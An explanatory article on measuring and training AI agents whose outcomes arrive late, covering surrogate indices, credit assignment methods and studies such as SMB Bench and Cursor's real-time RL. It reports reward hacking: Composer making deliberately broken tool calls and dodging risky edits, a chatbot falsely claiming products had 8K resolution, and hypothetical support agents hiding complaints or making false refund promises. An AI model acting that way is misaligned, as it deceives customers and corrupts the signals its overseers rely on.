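Outcomes are most useful for deciding what to investigate. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a shift among health regulators toward using data to target inspections, partly to reduce the burden on hospitals. A company can likewise use its logs to choose which cases to review, as long as it also reviews some at random.

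Suppose the shop's chart raises an alarm after 40 complaints about refunds. Reviewers first check that no complaint appears twice, that the shop hasn't made complaining easier and that the agent's cases haven't become harder. They then read the logs of the 40 cases and find that the agent never called the refund tool in 26. They find the same fault in 6 of 200 complaint-free refund cases sampled at random from the same weeks.

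Now that the reviewers know what to look for, a program can search all 5,000 refund cases from that period for those where the agent promised a refund but made no tool call. If the sample is representative, the search will find about 150 customers who were owed money and had not complained. The shop can pay them, stop the agent from handling refunds and let it continue with delivery questions. It can also run the same search every night to find any new missing refund within a day.

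## When can an early signal stand in for a late outcome?

An early measurement used in place of a late outcome is called a surrogate. For example, the shop's nightly search can find a missing refund long before the customer complains. The missing refund is a good surrogate because it causes the complaint. Other early measurements, such as customer ratings, are less closely connected to the outcome and can improve while the outcome gets worse. In one simulated business, better daily scores lowered profit over 90 days.

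### When early and late results disagree

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) compares the early and late effects of calculus professors, using records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors for required courses. Every introductory class had the same syllabus and exams, and the professors divided up the grading so that none could favor their own students. The students then had to take more advanced courses that built on calculus, such as aeronautics.

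Professors whose students did well in calculus tended to have students who did worse in later courses. When Carrell and West ranked the professors on both effects, the correlation between the rankings was −0.68, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The professor with the worst effect on later courses ranked seventh for calculus results and sixth in student ratings. On all six rating questions the study reports, professors with higher ratings had better calculus results and worse later results. Professors saw the exam in advance, which may be one reason. Less experienced professors had better calculus results and worse later ones, perhaps because they taught more closely to the exam.

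The size of the reversal is uncertain. The −0.68 correlation is calculated as if each professor's estimated rank were exact. The statistical model behind the ranks implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error that covers every possible value from −1 to 1. The study is good evidence that calculus grades don't reliably show which professors help students in the long run, but weaker evidence that professors whose students get higher grades help them less in the long run.

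Ratings can also mislead when a company uses them to train an AI system. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers played by an AI model. Some chatbots learned from ratings that the shoppers gave right after the conversation. Others learned from ratings given after the shoppers had decided what to buy and found out whether the product met their needs. The AI model also simulated these consequences, which did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed about a product, so the chatbot could not improve them by exaggerating.

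When the chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' actual benefit fell. One chatbot said that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Liang and colleagues then ran an online experiment in which 200 people each shopped with one of two chatbots. They scored benefit as −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

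| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. The experiment used small models and an invented store, so the differences could be larger or smaller in real use. Simulated consequences are also a surrogate, and they help only if the simulation resembles what happens to customers.

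### Turning early measurements into a prediction

A company can learn from past cases how ratings relate to the late outcome, then use a new agent's ratings to predict its effect on that outcome. This lets the company use ratings without treating a good rating as success. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) explains when this works.

Suppose that satisfied customers return with the same problem 5% of the time and other customers 25% of the time. If the old agent satisfies 70% of customers, the overall return rate is

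0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 11%.

If a new agent satisfies 90%, the predicted rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%.

The shop can make this prediction as soon as the ratings arrive.

The surrogate index extends the calculation to several early measurements. Let S be the early measurements, X the facts known before the agent started and Y the late outcome. The index is

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x],

which is the average late outcome among past cases with early measurements s and background facts x. The shop randomly assigns new cases to the old and new agents, computes the index for every case and compares the two averages.

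Random assignment shows that the agents caused the difference in early measurements. Going from there to the late outcome requires two more assumptions:

- **Surrogacy:** once we know the early measurements and background facts, knowing which agent handled the case tells us nothing more about the late outcome. If W is the agent, this is W ⊥ Y | S, X among the new cases, where ⊥ means "is independent of" and the vertical bar means "given". Ross Prentice proposed this criterion for medical trials in 1989.
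- **Comparability:** early measurements predict the late outcome in the same way in the past cases and the new ones. If P records which of these two groups a case belongs to, this is P ⊥ Y | S, X. The past cases must also cover the range of early measurements found in the new ones.

### How the prediction can fail

Suppose the new agent raised satisfaction by promising refunds that it never issued, and its satisfied customers now return 20% of the time. The true return rate is

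0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 25% = 20.5%,

almost three times the predicted 7%. Surrogacy has failed because satisfied customers of the new agent return more often than satisfied customers of the old one. This can happen even if the agent is not deliberately exploiting the measure. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in their human study. Immediate ratings were significantly correlated with shoppers' benefit for the chatbot trained on simulated consequences, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings.

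Adding a billing system check could fix the prediction. Suppose satisfied customers return 5% of the time if the shop issued the promised refund and 80% of the time if it didn't. If one in five of the new agent's satisfied customers never got the refund, the index correctly predicts that 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of its satisfied customers will return. But the shop can learn the 80% figure only if its past cases include some missing refunds.

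Comparability can fail even when the agent is honest. Suppose the shop learned its return rates from clothing orders, but the new agent handles electronics, where satisfied customers return 10% of their orders and others return 40%. Raising the share of satisfied customers from 70% to 90% lowers the return rate from 19% to 13%. Using its clothing rates, the shop would correctly predict a fall, but of 4 percentage points instead of 6.

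Hidden differences between customers cause another error, which *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) examines. People with simple problems may be more likely to be satisfied and less likely to return, whatever the agent does. If that explains half of the 20-point gap between satisfied and dissatisfied customers, raising satisfaction to 90% lowers returns by only 2 points. The shop can correct for this if it recorded how simple each problem was.

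### A heart treatment that increased deaths

Doctors once hoped that suppressing the extra heartbeats some patients have after a heart attack would prevent sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with the drugs encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra heartbeats medication could suppress. The researchers stopped giving the two drugs early because too many patients were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%).

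Anyone who judged the drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats would have expected fewer deaths. The drugs must have increased the risk of death in some other way, which the researchers could not identify at the time. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. Tracking nonfatal problems such as fainting and heart failure would not have revealed the danger either, because they were about equally common in both groups.

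A surrogate that fails in one setting may still work in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended CAST's results to patients with other heart conditions, although everyone in the trial had had a heart attack within the previous two years. Similarly, a shop may find ratings useful for judging an agent that answers questions about opening hours, even if they are misleading for its refund agent.

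### A test against nine years of results

Athey and colleagues tested the surrogate index on GAIN, a job-training program for welfare recipients in California. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned people in Riverside County to the program or to a comparison group. Researchers later obtained nine years of employment records. The program raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points.

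Athey and colleagues then acted as if they had only the early records from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people from three other counties to learn how early employment, earnings and welfare payments predicted employment over the full nine years. The table compares estimates from the index with estimates that assume the program's average early effect would last.

| Early records used | Effect if the early average lasts | Effect predicted by the index |
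|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 9 months | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 18 months | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 3 years | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

With 18 months of records, the index came close to the true effect, while the simple assumption gave an estimate nearly twice the true effect. But only the nine-year results show that 18 months was long enough. An estimate from nine months of records would have been a third too low. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies.

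They also used the nine-year records to test the assumptions. Surrogacy held up well with 18 months of early data, because being in the program predicted almost nothing about later employment beyond what those data already predicted. But comparability did not hold. Employment in Riverside over the nine years was about 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with similar backgrounds and early results. The prediction may still have been accurate because a constant gap affects the program and comparison groups equally and cancels out when one average is subtracted from the other. A gap that was larger for people who did well early on would not cancel out.

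Without the assumptions, we can learn little about the late outcome from the early data. If surrogacy might be false, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4 points.

### How surrogates perform at online companies

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online companies that run thousands of experiments a year. Most thought that a change's short-term and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. Improvements in content quality were among the exceptions. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months. An agent that stops making false promises might likewise get worse ratings at first.

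The experts also found it hard to improve on a very simple surrogate, the same measure over a shorter period. For a support agent, this could mean predicting twelve weeks of complaints from those in the first week, much as the chain-ladder method does.

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix to test whether an index based on two weeks of data would lead to the same decisions as two months of data. Of the changes that passed on the index, 79% also passed on the two-month results, but the index caught only 65% of the changes that passed at two months. The overall rate of agreement can be high despite such misses. If 20 of 200 changes passed at two months, the index would catch 13 of them and wrongly pass three or four others. It would match the two-month results for about 95% of all changes while missing about a third of the improvements.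 The two-month results also contain random error, which may account for some of the disagreements.

Hidden differences between users can make ordinary records misleading, so the experts preferred to learn the link between early and late results from past experiments. For example, a shop could check whether earlier changes that raised satisfaction also lowered returns. Chance can still distort this comparison, because a group that happens to contain more easygoing customers will have both higher satisfaction and fewer returns. The shop can avoid this by randomly splitting the customers in each experiment into two halves, then measuring the effect on satisfaction in one half and on returns in the other. This method requires many long experiments, which few companies have.

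### Updating a forecast as results arrive

A company can update its forecast of a late outcome as new measurements arrive, instead of relying on one early measurement. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a method developed for Spotify that revises its forecasts every day. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results. Here the options are new podcasts, and the late outcome is the number of days on which a listener returns to a podcast in the 59 days after discovering it.

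The method starts with what usually happens to new podcasts and adjusts the forecast as listening data arrive. With a single early measurement, the calculation is

forecast = usual late result + C / (V + N) × (early result − usual early result).

C is the covariance between early and late results across past podcasts, meaning how much the two results vary together. V is the variance of the early results, and N is the random error in the new podcast's early result. N shrinks as more people listen.

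The same formula works for complaints. Suppose agents usually draw complaints in 2% of cases within one week and 6% within twelve, and each extra percentage point in the first week has gone with 2 extra points by the twelfth (C/V = 2). A new agent draws complaints in 3% of cases in its first week. If the shop has so many cases that N is close to zero, the forecast is 6 + 2 × 1 = 8%. If it has few cases and N is as large as V, the forecast is 7%. The full method applies the formula to all the daily results together.

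The algorithm draws a random value from each podcast's range of plausible results and recommends the podcast with the highest value. Podcasts with uncertain forecasts therefore still get some listeners, which makes their forecasts more accurate.

With data from many listeners, the first eight days explained half of the variation between podcasts in the late outcome, and the first month explained 95%. McDonald and colleagues then simulated 180 days of recommendations for 200 podcasts. An algorithm that waited for complete results could learn nothing for the first two months. One that used only next-day returns by listeners did well for about a month, but then kept recommending mediocre podcasts. The impatient bandit did better than both. In a later *Impatient Bandits* paper, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) report that the approach also brought large benefits in a live test and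 that Spotify now uses it.

The forecast must approach the true total as more days pass because early listening days are part of that total, but a forecast based on customer ratings may not become accurate in the same way. The early forecasts also assume, as chain-ladder estimates do, that new options will develop like old ones. If complaints about a new support agent arrive unusually late, the algorithm will send it more cases in the meantime.

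### Checking a surrogate when the agent changes

Sigerson and colleagues give no fixed schedule for checking surrogates, but they warn that surrogates go out of date and may not work for a different type of change. For example, a company might find that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If it then sends everyone a notification every seventh day, activity on day 7 will rise but will no longer predict activity on day 60 well.

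After any change to an AI agent's model, instructions or training that could affect how it earns its early scores, it makes sense to check whether those scores still predict the late outcome. This check matters most when the company has started training the agent on the early scores themselves.

Once the late outcomes arrive, the shop can compare return rates under the old and new versions, separately for satisfied and dissatisfied customers. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, it needs about 70 satisfied customers per version to detect a rise in their return rate from 5% to 20%, and about 2,200 per version to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. The smaller rise would still matter because it would make the new agent's overall return rate 8.8% instead of the predicted 7%, eliminating almost half of the expected improvement.

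Such checks are hard for online platforms because they have to keep some users on an old version for months. A support agent is easier to check, since a customer whose case has closed can still complain after the shop withdraws the version that handled it. The shop should therefore keep following the customers of versions it withdrew early. Otherwise, most of its long-term evidence will come from versions that looked good at the start, a problem Sigerson and colleagues point out for platforms.

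If late outcomes take three months and the shop replaces its agent every month, the latest complete check will always be of an agent about three versions old. The shop can still use the surrogate for decisions that are easy to undo, such as giving a new version more delivery questions. It should wait for the late outcomes before letting that version issue large refunds.

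## How can an agent be trained on outcomes that arrive late?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on the results of its actions instead of on examples of good work. After the agent acts, it receives a number called a reward, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. A complaint could serve as a negative reward, but if the agent has taken hundreds of steps before the complaint arrives, it is hard to work out which of them caused it, a problem called credit assignment. By then, the company may also have replaced the version of the agent that made the mistake.

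Many training methods discount future rewards, so a reward counts for less the further away it is. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of its weight, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid a complaint that arrives that late. With a discount of 0.999, the reward would keep 61% of its weight.

Without discounting, the complaint keeps its full weight, but the outcome used to judge each action also includes the random effects of everything that followed it. Suppose a run has 100 steps, each of which randomly moves the final result by about $1, and one early choice is worth an extra $1. The random movements add up to about √100 × $1 = $10. At the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, detecting the value of that choice takes about 1,600 runs with each option. If the learner could isolate the result of that one step, about 16 runs with each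 option would be enough.

### Learning from the next prediction

Temporal-difference learning (TD) reduces the noise by learning from predictions instead of waiting for the final result. The learner keeps a predicted future reward, V(s), for each situation s. After each step it moves the prediction toward the reward it just received plus its prediction for the next situation, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)].

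Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount and α sets how far each update moves the prediction.

Suppose a refund agent looks up an order, promises a refund without calling the refund tool, and closes the case. A complaint follows, and the agent loses 100 points. All predictions start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.1, and there is no discount. The first complaint moves the prediction for "case closed" to −10 and leaves the others unchanged. The second such case moves "refund promised" to −1, and the third moves "order looked up" to −0.1. The penalty's effect moves back one step per case and weakens as it goes. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proved that the number of updates TD needs to correct its errors can grow exponentially with the length of the delay.

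TD also has trouble when different situations look the same. If the learner sees only the messages, "refund promised" looks identical whether or not the agent called the tool. TD then gives both situations the same average value and cannot learn which one leads to complaints. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes this problem. It also describes a problem with a common variant of TD, which passes a reward back over many steps at once but gives the most recent actions the most credit. In the refund case, this variant would give the most blame for a complaint to the agent's last action, a harmless goodbye.

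### Sharing out the result afterwards

RUDDER, the method of Arjona-Medina and colleagues, trains a separate model to predict the final result from each point in a run. It then rewards each step by how much that step changed the prediction. In the refund case, the calculation might look like this:

| Moment | Predicted result | Reward for this moment |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation starts | −4 | −4 |
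| Agent looks up the order | −4 | 0 |
| Agent promises a refund without calling the tool | −40 | −36 |
| Agent closes the case | −40 | 0 |
| Customer complains | −100 | −60 |

The rewards still add up to −100, so the agent's best behavior hasn't changed. But the false promise now has its own penalty, so the agent no longer has to trace the complaint back past the goodbye to the promise. The final −60 is the part of the penalty that the model could not predict. If the customer had never complained, the final reward would have been +40, and the promise would still have received a penalty of 36 points.

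Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested the method on 52 Atari video games. Training with the method was faster than training without it on 32 games and reached higher final scores on 29. The improvement was clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. The researchers warn that the prediction model has difficulty with very long runs and that its errors can create false rewards. The model also has to learn from finished runs, so a company would still need to wait for its first batch of complaints. After that, the model could score new cases immediately, but its predictions would be a surrogate for the complaints.

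Hindsight credit assignment starts from the outcome and asks how much more common an action was in the runs that led to it. Suppose the agent skips the refund tool in 5% of refund cases, but in 50% of those that end in a complaint. The ratio is 10, so skipping the tool makes a complaint ten times as likely as usual. If the agent opens with a polite greeting in 90% of all cases and 90% of those with complaints, the ratio is 1 and the greeting gets no blame. The method multiplies each reward by the ratio minus 1. If 4% of all refund cases draw a complaint, the average effect of skipping the tool is

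0.04 × (10 − 1) × (−100) = −36,

the same as in the table.

How recently the agent acted doesn't matter here, and the learner can use one complaint to evaluate actions the agent didn't take in that case. But the ratio has to account for differences between cases, or an apology that the agent uses only with angry customers will appear to cause complaints. Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on small illustrative problems. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that it was still unclear how to learn the ratios efficiently from limited data.

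### Comparing runs of the same task

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses the result of the whole run, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same task several times. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight runs succeed (reward 1) and two fail (reward 0), each success scores +0.54 and each failure −1.62.

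GRPO then applies that number to every token, or piece of text, the model wrote during the run. In a failed refund case, the greeting gets the same −1.62 as the false promise. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, explains why this matters more for agents than for models that solve math problems in a single answer. In one test on software tasks, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, so one wrong tool call near the start could lower the score of dozens of correct actions.

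GRPO also provides no training signal when all the runs in a group get the same reward. If 4% of cases lead to complaints, about 72% of groups of eight will contain none (0.96⁸). It generally needs simulated tasks too, because real customers won't repeat a conversation.

### Scoring single steps

Several methods from 2026 try to give each step its own credit. *ProCAP* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to judge whether each turn followed the task's rules, used the available information correctly, and made progress. In one example, an agent that has to delete a song from every playlist deletes it from one but overlooks another playlist it has already seen. The progress scores +0.5 and the oversight −0.6, for a total of −0.1.

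A turn that breaks a central rule gets a credit of at most −0.9, whatever else it achieved. The rules include truthfulness, so a false claim about a refund should get a low score even if it leaves the customer happy. Zhong and colleagues add these scores to GRPO's result for the whole run, and the scores still provide information when every run in a group ends the same way. Across three sets of agent tasks, their method scored on average 4.1 points higher than GRPO alone with a small model and 9.9 points higher with a larger one. *DRACO* (2026) also replaces GRPO's single number with separate credit for each step, based on rubrics.

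A judge can be wrong, so another approach relies on results alone. GiGPO, a 2025 method, finds situations that several runs reached and compares how those runs ended. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can reward luck. In the paper's example, seven runs take action A and six of them succeed, while a single run takes action B and also succeeds. GiGPO's formula gives B a credit of about +0.4 and A an average of about −0.05, although one success is very little evidence about B.

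Li, Zhou and colleagues pull the success rates of rarely tried actions toward the average. They also shrink the credit when runs that took the same action ended very differently. In the example, the choice between A and B explains only 2% of the variation in results, so the credit for B falls below 0.03. On WebShop, a simulated shopping task, these corrections raised the success rate over GiGPO by 7.3 points with a small model, but by only 2.3 points with a larger one, from 72.4% to 74.7%.

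*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't go back and try something else. The researchers score a step without repeating it, by comparing the action's probability under a model before and after reinforcement learning. Actions that training made more likely get higher scores. So far they have used these scores to choose among finished runs, predict failures and locate errors, but not to train agents.

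Step scores don't necessarily show what caused the outcome. Zhang proves that a log of what an agent saw and did can be consistent with opposite conclusions. Suppose an agent telephones half of its customers and emails the rest, based on something the log leaves out, and every case goes well. The log would look the same whether telephoning would have worked for everyone and emailing only for those it emailed, or emailing would have worked for everyone and telephoning only for those it telephoned. Zhang also shows that rerunning each alternative from the exact situation before the action gives a valid answer, as long as everything afterwards follows the same rules.

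### What delay costs a learner

Suppose a shop sends each refund case to one of two agents and uses the results to decide which agent gets more cases. Theorists use the term regret for how much worse the results are than if the shop had used the better agent from the start. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* that how much delay increases regret depends on whether conditions are stable.

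If each agent's complaint rate stays constant, delay adds only a limited amount to the regret. That amount is at most the largest number of the worse agent's cases awaiting outcomes at once, multiplied by the difference between the agents' complaint rates. With 100 cases a day and outcomes that take 20 days, at most about 2,000 cases are waiting. If the worse agent's complaint rate is 1 percentage point higher, the delay adds at most about 20 complaints, even if the shop keeps learning for years.

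Delay can increase regret much more if conditions change in the worst possible way. For that situation, Joulani and colleagues run many copies of the learner, and each copy handles a new case only after seeing the outcome of its last one. With 2,000 cases waiting, the shop needs 2,001 copies, and each learns from a tiny share of the data. Regret typically grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the delay multiplies the guaranteed limit on regret by √2,001, or about 45.

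Joulani and colleagues could not prove that delay must have a multiplying effect when a learner sees only the result of the option it chose. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives a newer limit for changing conditions, roughly √(TK) + √D, where T is the number of cases, K the number of options and D the total of all delays. The effect of delay is now additive here too, but the added amount keeps growing as cases accumulate. With two agents to choose from and 2,000 cases always awaiting results, √D is about 32 times √(TK).

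### Old feedback for a new version

These limits assume that the options stay the same, but companies keep changing their agents. Feedback on an old version reflects what that version did, and the new one may behave differently. Suppose the old version offered store credit in 50% of refund cases and the new one offers it in 10%. The usual correction, importance weighting, weights each old case by the new version's probability of taking the same action divided by the old version's. Store-credit cases count 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times and the others 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times.

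In a long case, the weights for each step multiply. If the new version is 1.2 times as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, the case gets a weight of about 38. If it is 0.8 times as likely, the weight is about 0.01. A handful of cases can dominate the training as a result. Engineers often cap the weights, which reduces the noise but leaves part of the mismatch between the versions uncorrected. Weighting cannot correct for actions that the old version never took.

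The effect of an action can also depend on what the agent does next. The old version's promises of refunds may have done no harm because it called the refund tool afterwards. If the new version often skips that call, the old records will make its promises look safer than they are.

### A simulated business with delayed consequences

*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulator for studying how agents handle such delays. In it, an agent spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler. The agent starts a new conversation every morning and can learn what happened before only from the business's records and its own notes. It can search the records, compare suppliers, place orders and update its notes.

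Some effects of the agent's decisions on the business are easy to miss. When a shelf is empty, the records don't show how many shoppers would have bought something. In some versions of the simulation, restaurants order less in the weeks after incomplete deliveries, and they cut their orders by two-thirds if deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks. The agent can prevent these shortfalls by having missing items bought automatically at a local market, where they cost about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

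The simulator has six businesses, each under three conditions, for 18 tasks. In normal quarters, restaurants don't react to incomplete deliveries. In customer-loss quarters they do, and in supplier-shock quarters the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from Day 21. The three conditions look identical on the first day. Bansal and colleagues ran 16 models three times on each task and obtained 859 valid results. They also tested a fixed rule that calculates orders from the previous two weeks' demand and always uses the cheapest supplier.

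| Buyer | Average profit per quarter |
|---|---|
| Program that knows the future | $16,923 |
| Program using expert wholesalers' methods | $10,795 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 |
| Fixed rule | $6,412 |
| GPT-6 Luna (lowest of the 16 models) | −$8,667 |

The other 12 models fell between the fixed rule and GPT-6 Luna. Even the three models that beat the rule on average did not beat it in every run.

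For nine of the models, Bansal and colleagues examined the 323 quarters in which incomplete deliveries drove restaurants away. In 21.4% of those quarters, the agent wrote that its own shortfalls had caused the fall in orders. It also extended protection to all six restaurants within three mornings in only 3.7% of the quarters. Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 runs but never acted on it in time.

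The 3.7% understates how often agents protected their customers, because it leaves out protection that was already in place after the first two days. By Day 14 of the customer-loss quarters, GPT-6 Astra was protecting 93.5% of restaurant orders and Gemini 4 Argon was protecting all of them. In one run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two restaurants on Day 2, noticed on Day 10 that the other four had roughly halved their orders, and protected those four the same morning.

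In ordinary purchasing, too, agents often did not act on what they had written. In 107 of the 136 cases where an agent had written down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Bansal and colleagues replayed cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted that it should restock but had not ordered enough. In the simulator, placing the orders described in the notes raised the quarter's result by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

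### Restarting from a saved morning

Bansal and colleagues then tried to train an open model, Qwen3.8-27B, to do better. Two earlier approaches had failed. When they rewarded an agent for single decisions about ordering onions, its score on those decisions rose but its profit over 90 days fell. They also trained a related model to copy 65,235 tool calls from 44 of the most profitable runs. When that model took over from Day 60, it broke down in 17 of 24 attempts and never beat the original run, possibly because the public records left out the reasoning behind the calls.

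The method they settled on uses the ability to restore any earlier state of the simulated business:

1. Pick a finished run by another model and a morning between Day 60 and Day 85.
2. Replay the run up to that morning.
3. Let the model in training continue to the end of the quarter four times, with the same future demand and supplier problems each time.
4. Give a continuation 1 if it makes more profit than the original run and 0 if it makes less or crashes.
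5. Subtract the average of the four scores from each score, then divide by that average.

If one continuation out of four wins, it gets (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = +3 and the others get −1. If all four win or all four lose, the model learns nothing from them. The table shows four continuations from the same morning, Day 60 of a Gemini 4 Argon run that ended with a $3,632 loss.

| Ordered in the first three days | Later shortfalls | Result for the quarter | Credit |
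|---|---|---|---|
| 1,364 kg | 19 kg | −$2,725 | +1 |
| 956 kg | 30 kg | −$2,883 | +1 |
| 667 kg | 110 kg | −$3,725 | −1 |
| 642 kg | 60 kg | −$3,737 | −1 |

Because everything before Day 60 was identical, the differences must come from what the model did afterwards. Zhang recommends this kind of comparison. But it applies to a whole continuation of up to 30 days, and every order within it still gets the same credit.

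The win-or-lose score also prevented a problem that appeared when Bansal and colleagues rewarded profit in dollars. A crash then counted as a $65,000 loss, so any continuation that finished looked excellent by comparison, even if it made thousands of dollars less than the original run. The share of continuations that finished fell from 100% to 69% over four updates, compared with 94% for the win-or-lose score.

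### How much the training helped

The final test used a business that the model had never seen in training. Each model completed only 12 quarters, with the same written instructions. The untrained model lost an average of $5,984 per quarter and the trained one lost $4,495. The improvement is $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about -$700 to $3,700.

The trained model's behavior changed more clearly. It switched off protection for restaurants 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 for the untrained model, and it lost more than $10,000 in only one quarter, compared with three. It recognized the effects of empty shelves about as often as before training (85.6% against 84.7%), so the training seems to have made it act more consistently on effects it could already recognize.

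On another business, which the researchers had used to develop the instructions, the trained model earned $1,203 more than the untrained model, but only if one failed quarter of the untrained model is counted as a $25,000 loss. Among completed quarters, the trained model earned $859 less. Better instructions made a much larger difference there, raising the average result from −$8,599 to $1,216 before this training. People had written those instructions after studying records from other businesses, so they did much of the learning from delayed consequences themselves.

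The trained model still managed its stock badly. In the final test it spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, and about 90% of its emergency spending came when it could have bought from wholesalers on credit. The instruction to keep stocks low may have contributed. Training also began on Day 60 at the earliest, so the model was never trained on how its stocking decisions in the first two months affected the rest of the quarter.

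All six businesses sell the same kind of goods under rules that the researchers chose. The researchers also selected conditions in which delayed consequences were large enough to matter, so the results don't show how often such consequences determine a real company's profits. To train an agent this way, a real wholesaler would need a simulator of its own customers. If the simulator got their reactions wrong, the agent would learn to please the simulated customers instead of the real ones.

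### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that users are much harder to simulate than a coding environment. The company collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for new faults and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

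This speed largely avoids the problem of outdated feedback, because nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is still noisy and they need large batches to see progress. In Cursor's own live tests, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. The company doesn't give sample sizes or margins of error, or say how long an edit had to stay. The model also found ways to exploit the reward, which Cursor had to correct.

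Users usually react within an hour of an edit, so the loop learns from mistakes they notice quickly. It misses bugs that a customer finds the following month, security flaws that nobody has discovered, and code that another developer later struggles to extend. If complaints took 20 days on average to arrive, with exponentially distributed delays, only about 1% would arrive within five hours. By day 20, Cursor could have released 96 newer versions, at one every five hours.

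Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will return only every few hours and will judge finished work instead of single edits. They are adapting the loop to such delays, but a bug can take months to surface. To use these later outcomes without slowing the loop, Cursor would need a surrogate, such as an early prediction of whether developers will have to repair the code.

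## What happens when agents are rewarded for late outcomes?

Agents rewarded for outcomes sometimes learn to keep bad outcomes from being counted. Cursor has twice caught its coding model, Composer, doing this by exploiting cases that the reward did not score. Rewards based on complaints and other late outcomes leave many more cases unscored.

### Two gaps in Cursor's reward

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally dropped any case from training if a tool call was invalid. Jackson and colleagues describe how Composer learned to make deliberately broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

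Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and the model has a 20% chance of succeeding at a task. Trying earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. Dropping a case with a broken call has roughly the same effect as scoring it zero, so the model does better by making a broken call than by trying whenever its chance of success is below 50%. Cursor now counts broken calls as failures, which score −1 in this example, so trying is never worse.

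In the other case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made. The model learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Composer would have ended up editing code much less often, but Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function. This flaw in the reward is harder to fix because questions are often useful. If a question raises the chance of a good edit from 40% to 80%, the model should ask it, and a rule that counted every question as a failure would teach it to guess.

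A support agent rewarded for avoiding complaints could create missing data in similar ways. If the shop counts complaints for 30 days, the agent could tell customers that refunds take six weeks. It could send unhappy customers to a phone line whose records nobody matches to the chat. It could also hand every hard case to a human, much as Keeta's agent did after preference optimization.

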